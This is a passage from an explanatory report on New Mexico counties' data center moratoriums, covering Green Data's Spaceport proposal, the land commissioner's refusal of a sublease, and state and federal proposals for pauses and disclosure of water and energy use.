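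The commission may have changed by then. Cari Powell, who had told Bak that he could not replant the desert, was the Democratic nominee for the District 1 seat, according to Paterson. Coverage of the data center dispute does not seem to include the November result. The moratorium passed unanimously without Powell, so the seat matters more for the permanent rules, because commissioners could easily disagree about how far to restrict landowners.

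### Green Data's return to Spaceport America

By July, Green Data was again pursuing a data center at Spaceport America, the state-owned launch site in Sierra County. Bowling reported that Bak had contacted the Spaceport before he spoke to New Mexico Tech, while his projects in Illinois were struggling. Suzanne Carlstedt, a supporter of the Spaceport, told the Sierra County commissioners that she felt betrayed to learn that the talks went back to 2021, according to the Sierra County Citizen article *Sierra County commissioners unanimously endorse 18-month moratorium to thwart data center*.

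More than 60 people attended that hearing on July 21. The agenda listed only a resolution opposing large data centers, which would have sent letters of concern to state leaders. Commissioner Sandy Jones wanted a moratorium instead, Bowling reported. Jones expected the legislature to take up the issue and thought a moratorium would carry more weight than a letter to officials who were about to leave office. The commissioners unanimously agreed to an 18-month moratorium, which lasts until January 2028. A later article in Sierra County Citizen dates the vote to July 14, but the resolution published by Sierra County gives July 21.

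About half of the audience spoke against data centers. Joan Baker, one of the few people who spoke in favor, works for a construction union and had formed a nonprofit to train young people from Sierra and three other counties. She said they would probably end up working in Santa Teresa, El Paso or Pecos, Texas, where companies were building data centers. Nate Stephens, a local developer, wanted a task force to look at the county's geothermal energy, brackish water and minerals. "A moratorium is not a strategy, it is a pause," he said. His criticism would also apply to Socorro County if its committee produced nothing.

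The commissioners were less clear about what they had paused. The resolution covers the "approval or support" of any data center in the county, whatever its size, "to the extent permitted by law". In it, the commissioners also acknowledge that the county has no regulatory authority at the Spaceport. Yet James Paxon, the commission's chair, said the Spaceport would need the commissioners' approval for a data center. Sierra County Citizen reported that the moratorium covered only private land, which is more consistent with the resolution than Paxon's statement.

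### The private meeting on August 19

Bak met local officials on August 19 to discuss a much smaller project. The mayors of Truth or Consequences and Elephant Butte attended the unannounced meeting, and Paxon joined by phone. Paxon said open-meetings rules did not apply because no other members of the local governing bodies took part, so none had a quorum.

The details of the plan come from a transcript full of errors. Richard Holcomb, Elephant Butte's mayor, recorded the meeting and transcribed it with a computer program. Project Consequences, a group of residents opposed to data centers, obtained the transcript, and Tom Sharpe wrote about it for Sierra County Citizen. The transcript does not identify the speakers, so Sharpe worked out who some of them were from the names and subjects they mentioned. He first reported each building's load as 5,000 megawatts, then corrected it to 5 megawatts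 after a reader noticed the mistake.

A speaker, presumably Bak, described two buildings of 11,000 square feet. Each would draw about 5 megawatts and hold about 15,000 gallons of water in a closed cooling loop. Machines would take the water from the air, and each machine could supposedly yield 125,000 gallons a year, leaving some for the Spaceport's other needs. Together, the two buildings would have drawn 1/200 of the power of the data center Bak had proposed in Socorro.

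The water figures are plausible at this size. A typical American household uses 15,000 gallons in about two months, not in a year as Sharpe's article says. At Project Jupiter's ratio of water to computing power, each loop would need about 5,000 gallons. Even a machine that produced half as much as the company said could fill both loops in one monsoon season.

The article's figure of 20 to 25 acres of solar panels for each building is too low. Panels on that much land would produce about 5 megawatts in full sun, but would average little more than 1 megawatt over a year. At the ratio of panels to computers that Bak proposed in Socorro, each building would need about 125 acres of panels, plus batteries. The Spaceport has about 18,000 acres, so land would probably have been easier to find there than at New Mexico Tech.

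Other parts of the transcript are hard to interpret. A speaker said the water flushed from the system every 10 to 15 years would contain only "food grade" chemicals, then mentioned plastic, metal and lead. The speaker may have given a garbled answer, or the transcription program may have recorded it incorrectly.

Much of the conversation was about the opposition. One speaker called it an internationally funded disinformation campaign and suggested using public records requests to investigate who was behind it. Sharpe's article mentions no evidence for this. The participants preferred to approach state senator Crystal Diamond Brantley rather than state representative Rebecca Dow, because Dow was running for re-election and had to be careful. Green Data had already lost a lot of trust in Socorro through its secrecy, and a private meeting was a poor way to start again.

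### The land commissioner's refusal

On September 3, two weeks after the meeting, State Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard wrote that she would not approve any data centers, including Aetherion's, Bowling reported. Aetherion, another of Bak's companies, wanted to sublease part of the site that the Spaceport leases from her office. Garcia Richard added that Sierra County's moratorium applied to activities at the Spaceport.

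That last statement is hard to reconcile with the county's resolution. The discrepancy may not have mattered, since a landowner can usually refuse a sublease without relying on a county's rules. Garcia Richard had already used her office's control of land against Project Jupiter. In July, she refused for the second time to let a gas pipeline for the project cross a short stretch of state land, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026).

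Scott McLaughlin, the Spaceport's executive director, said he would abide by her letter but left open the possibility of working with Bak after any applicable moratoriums expire. The Spaceport had said in July that it had not signed a lease or development agreement with Green Data. Bak did not respond to Bowling's request for comment in September, and no revised plan seems to have emerged by early December.

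Term limits require Garcia Richard to leave office at the end of 2026, and her successor could reverse her refusal. Sierra County's moratorium lasts another year after that, but its legal force at the Spaceport is doubtful. If the new commissioner were willing to approve a sublease, Green Data could try again before January 2028. On private land, Socorro County's moratorium ends about six months before Sierra County's.

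### What Santa Fe, Grant and Bernalillo counties did

Santa Fe County had no data center project to stop when its commissioners adopted their moratorium on June 30, three weeks after Socorro County's vote. It took effect immediately. Commissioner Lisa Cacari Stone, one of the two sponsors, said she had been looking at data center trends since the news of Project Jupiter and then Socorro, Bowling reported. She called the measure "prevention, not prohibition forever."

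Santa Fe County's original draft set a 12-month moratorium, which the commissioners extended to 18 months. They chose the one-megawatt threshold so developers could not avoid the rules with a 99-megawatt project. Staff must develop standards for noise, waste heat, water, electricity and other matters. The commissioners also told staff to report on their progress at least twice, according to the county. Those reports will let residents check whether the county is using the time. Socorro County's committee has not yet given residents a way to do this.

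Grant County residents learned from a legal notice in the Silver City newspaper on August 27 that a company called Site Layer 1 planned a gas-powered data center on a remote ranch near the Mexican border. According to Searchlight New Mexico, the notice listed the expected pollutants and the company's plan to apply for an air quality permit by October 1, but did not mention water.

The project could burn about 2.3 million cubic feet of gas an hour, enough to generate roughly 300 megawatts. Allyson Siwik, who runs a local environmental group, estimated that it could use up to 6,500 acre-feet of water a year. That looks high unless the power plant would also use a lot of water, because cooling 300 megawatts of computers entirely by evaporation would take about 3,800 acre-feet a year.

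Commissioner Nancy Stephens based her proposed moratorium on Socorro County's. According to Searchlight New Mexico, she hoped to bring it up on September 24, but the commissioners approved a one-year pause on October 22, after hearing from a developer of the project. James Kenney, the state's environment secretary, had told the company that meeting the minimum notice requirements was not enough for a data center, and asked which officials and community leaders it had met before publishing the notice.

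Bernalillo County chose not to adopt a moratorium and relied on its conditions for tax incentives. Commissioner Eric Olivas, who sponsored the conditions, was not worried that they would drive companies away, and said the county did not want developers who would not meet them. He thought Meta's data center in Los Lunas would qualify, GovTech reported.

| County | Measure | Scope | What prompted it | End of the pause |
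|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socorro | One-year moratorium, June 9 | Data centers and related infrastructure on unincorporated land | Green Data's 2 GW proposal | June or July 2027 |
| Santa Fe | 18-month moratorium, June 30 | Data centers of one megawatt or more | No local project; the sponsor cited Project Jupiter and Socorro | End of December 2027 |
| Sierra | 18-month moratorium, July 21 | Any data center, as far as the law permits | Green Data's Spaceport proposal | January 2028 |
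| Grant | One-year moratorium, October 22 | Proposal modeled on Socorro County's | Site Layer 1's gas-powered project | October 2027 |
| Bernalillo | Conditions on tax incentives | Developers seeking incentives | Concern about getting a good deal for lost tax revenue | No pause |

Bernalillo County's approach gives developers clear terms immediately, but only if they want the incentives. Santa Fe County's moratorium covers more projects and sets reporting dates. Socorro and Grant counties have less time to write rules, and probably fewer staff to do it.

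Bianca Sopoci-Belknap of the environmental group Earth Care told the Santa Fe County commissioners that many counties lacked their resources and could use Santa Fe's rules as a model. That would help Socorro County, but if Santa Fe County uses its full 18 months, it will finish the rules about half a year after Socorro County's moratorium ends. Socorro County would then have to work from an early draft, extend its moratorium or rely on the state.

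### Whether pauses move projects to other counties

Olivas worries that a developer who is unwelcome in one county will go to another. While some counties consider moratoriums, he said, others will "roll out the red carpet". He considers this a serious problem for a resource like water, which people use statewide. For example, if a data center left Socorro County and bought rights to Rio Grande water in Valencia County, the next county upstream, it would still draw from the same river.

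The sequence of events only weakly supports treating Green Data's move to Sierra County as an example of what Olivas described, although it looks like one. Bak's talks with the Spaceport began several years before his proposal in Socorro. The university had also ended its agreement with him a week before Socorro County adopted its moratorium, so he would have needed another site whatever the commissioners decided. The project he took to the Spaceport was also a tiny fraction of the size of the 2-gigawatt data center he had proposed in Socorro.

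Bak did not find a more willing county either. Sierra County adopted its own, longer moratorium six weeks after Socorro County's, before the project could move there. News of other counties' votes and the lawmakers' push for a statewide bill probably contributed to the decision.

Green Data is a weak test of whether moratoriums push projects to other counties, though, because it had no known tenant and had never built a data center. A developer with financing and a customer who needed capacity soon might move quickly to a county such as Chaves, which approved Zenith's project, or Lea, where developers plan 7 gigawatts. The Grant County project does not settle the question either, because it began too early for the county moratoriums to have pushed it there. The rancher said that talks with developers had started more than a year before the notice, and the developer first contacted the state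 in December 2025, before any of the moratoriums.

Better evidence would be a developer who dropped a site in a county with a moratorium and soon proposed a similar project in a county without one. No such case seems to have become public in New Mexico by early December. But that is only six months after Socorro County's vote, and developers do not always announce the sites they reject.

Events at the Spaceport give some support to the argument that pauses buy time. The State Land Office said in July that it was reviewing Sierra County's moratorium and needed to talk to the county and the Spaceport. Garcia Richard then cited the moratorium in her refusal. The county had therefore influenced a decision on land it could not regulate, before it had written any rules.

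The time gained through the moratorium has not produced anything visible in Socorro County. The university's withdrawal had already removed the immediate threat, so the value of the year-long pause depends almost entirely on whether the county adopts rules. If it does not, the pause will have delayed a project that was not ready to build and left the county as exposed as before. Losing some projects to other places would be acceptable if the rules were good, since the county can do without a developer unwilling to publish a water budget. Those losses would be much harder to justify if the pause produced no rules.

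### The statewide moratorium bill

A statewide moratorium would address data center projects moving from one county to another. Several Democratic lawmakers announced in July that they would introduce one in the 2027 session. It would prohibit new large-scale data centers while the state decided how to evaluate their water use, energy demand, emissions, effect on electricity bills and benefits to communities, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *State Lawmakers To Introduce Data Center Moratorium In Upcoming Legislative Session*.

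The sponsors also want legislation to close what they call the "microgrid loophole". Critics say data centers running their own gas-fired microgrids can avoid clean-energy requirements that apply to utilities. Green Data's solar array would have been a microgrid too. A rule requiring renewable power would have suited the project as Bak described it, but might have prevented him from using gas to cover the winter shortfall.

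Representatives Angelica Rubio and Micaela Lara Cadena presented the idea of a state moratorium to an interim legislative committee in Socorro in August, but their main example was Project Jupiter, near their own districts. Rubio said the state needed a moratorium because of the way the project had been "forced on our communities," according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Doña Ana Democrats defend data center moratorium*. Lara Cadena said that Santa Teresa High School students were the group of people closest to the site, and that she had not seen a single New Mexico license plate in the construction workers' parking lots.

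*New Mexico Democratic lawmakers discuss possibilities for proposed statewide data center moratorium* (Bowling, 2026) reports that they also cited lawsuits accusing Doña Ana County officials of breaking the Open Meetings Act and voting on draft documents. Press coverage, including *Data center moratorium may come up in the next legislative session* (Salas, 2026), also links the bill to Project Jupiter. The state bill grew out of grievances over that project, and Socorro played a smaller role by providing a moratorium that other local governments could cite or copy.

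A ban on new projects might not affect Project Jupiter, because it is already under construction. The bill would matter more in places like Socorro. Unlike the county, the legislature can clearly regulate state university land, so a state law could cover the version of Green Data's project that the county was least sure it could stop.

Republicans on the committee asked what a moratorium would cost. Senator Jay Block asked whether the sponsors had analyzed the investment, construction jobs and tax revenue the state might lose. The sponsors had not finished such an analysis and said they would do any necessary work before the session. Representative Joshua Hernandez said people would keep posting cat pictures online and the data would still have to go somewhere. He asked whether the jobs and investment would be in New Mexico or another state.

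This is Olivas's worry on a larger scale, and a state moratorium cannot solve it. Santa Teresa is next to Texas, where counties have little power to block a data center. A developer who moved a few miles east could take jobs and tax revenue out of the state while still pumping from aquifers connected to New Mexico's. Some projects would be harder to move. Green Data needed a large site and wanted a university as a partner, and Project Jupiter's developers received a very large tax break from Doña Ana County.

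Lara Cadena and Rubio also still had to decide what counts as a data center. They pointed out that cloud storage can need far less energy than the largest AI data centers. Santa Fe County's one-megawatt threshold would cover many smaller sites, while a 100-megawatt threshold would have exempted both buildings discussed for the Spaceport.

Gentin and Bates reported that, as of December 2, lawmakers were still working out how long the moratorium should last and which rules should follow it. The session begins on January 19, 2027, with Linda Trujillo as the new Senate majority leader, and will include debate about data centers, according to *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation* (Johnson, 2026).

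The bill's effective date could matter to Socorro County because the county's moratorium might end before the state law begins. A 60-day session starting on January 19 ends on March 20, and new state laws normally take effect 90 days later, on June 18. If the moratorium ended on June 9, the county would have a nine-day gap between the two. If the moratorium is an ordinance and lasts into July, they would overlap. Lawmakers could make the bill effective as soon as the governor signs it, but that takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would probably require some Republican support.

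### Haaland's promised executive order

In September, Deb Haaland, the Democratic candidate for governor, said she would sign an executive order on her first day in office to pause new large data centers until stronger protections were in place, Jones reported. Gregg Hull, her Republican opponent, preferred to judge each project separately, according to local needs. The winner of the November 3 election takes office on January 1, 2027, almost three weeks before the legislative session, so Haaland's order would come before legislators could act. If Hull won, a moratorium bill would need his signature, though he campaigned against the idea.

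A governor cannot change the law by executive order, but could direct state departments under the governor's control to stop approving permits that a data center needs, such as air quality or building permits. In Socorro County, where the local government requires almost no permits, that might stop a project more effectively than any power the county has. A developer would probably sue, arguing that departments have a legal duty to decide on complete applications.

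Haaland's eight-point plan would require developers to build their own renewable power, use closed-loop water systems, consult communities and tribes, hire union workers from New Mexico, and post bonds to pay for cleanup. Counties could set stricter rules or ban data centers.

Bak had already promised his own solar power, and closed-loop cooling would have been the sensible choice for the site, so his plan could have met some of Haaland's main technical standards on paper. The cleanup bond would have been harder to provide, because removing about 17 million panels would be expensive and Green Data had not shown where its money would come from. Early consultation would also have been a problem, because Green Data's partner had kept the agreement quiet for two months.

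Project Jupiter complicated the pledge politically because Haaland's campaign had accepted $37,200 from Oracle and two of its executives. Hull called her moratorium announcement "suspicious" and an attempt at damage control. Haaland said that donations would not influence her and that she would discuss with her team whether to return them.

### Proposals from New Mexico's members of Congress

On August 25, US Representative Gabe Vasquez announced his support for two federal bills and presented Socorro County's moratorium as proof of his willingness to stand up to developers. His office's announcement, *Rep. Gabe Vasquez Demands Accountability from Data Center Developers* (2026), has a separate section on Socorro and also criticizes the use of force against opponents at a meeting on Project Jupiter.

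The FAIR Data Act would make large corporate users of electricity pay for the grid upgrades they need, so that households and small businesses do not. Green Data promised to stay off the grid, so the act would have made little difference to the company unless its data center had needed grid power in winter.

The Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act comes closer to providing the information Socorro County lacked. It would require developers to give state and local governments, including those still considering a project, information about a data center's water and energy use. Companies that refused could face fines of up to $20,000 a day, or about $7.3 million a year. That is a small amount for a project costing tens of billions of dollars, but a county could also treat a refusal as a reason to reject the project.

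Neither bill would give Socorro County the power to reject a data center. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce them again.

US Representative Teresa Leger Fernández, whose district covers much of northern New Mexico, went further in September and called for a pause on new data centers in the state. She wanted companies to show first that they could protect water, keep their electricity costs off families' bills and bring jobs to local communities, according to *U.S. Rep. Teresa Leger Fernández wants New Mexico to hit pause* (Jones, 2026). A member of Congress cannot impose a state moratorium, so her proposal, like the others, depends on the governor and state legislators.
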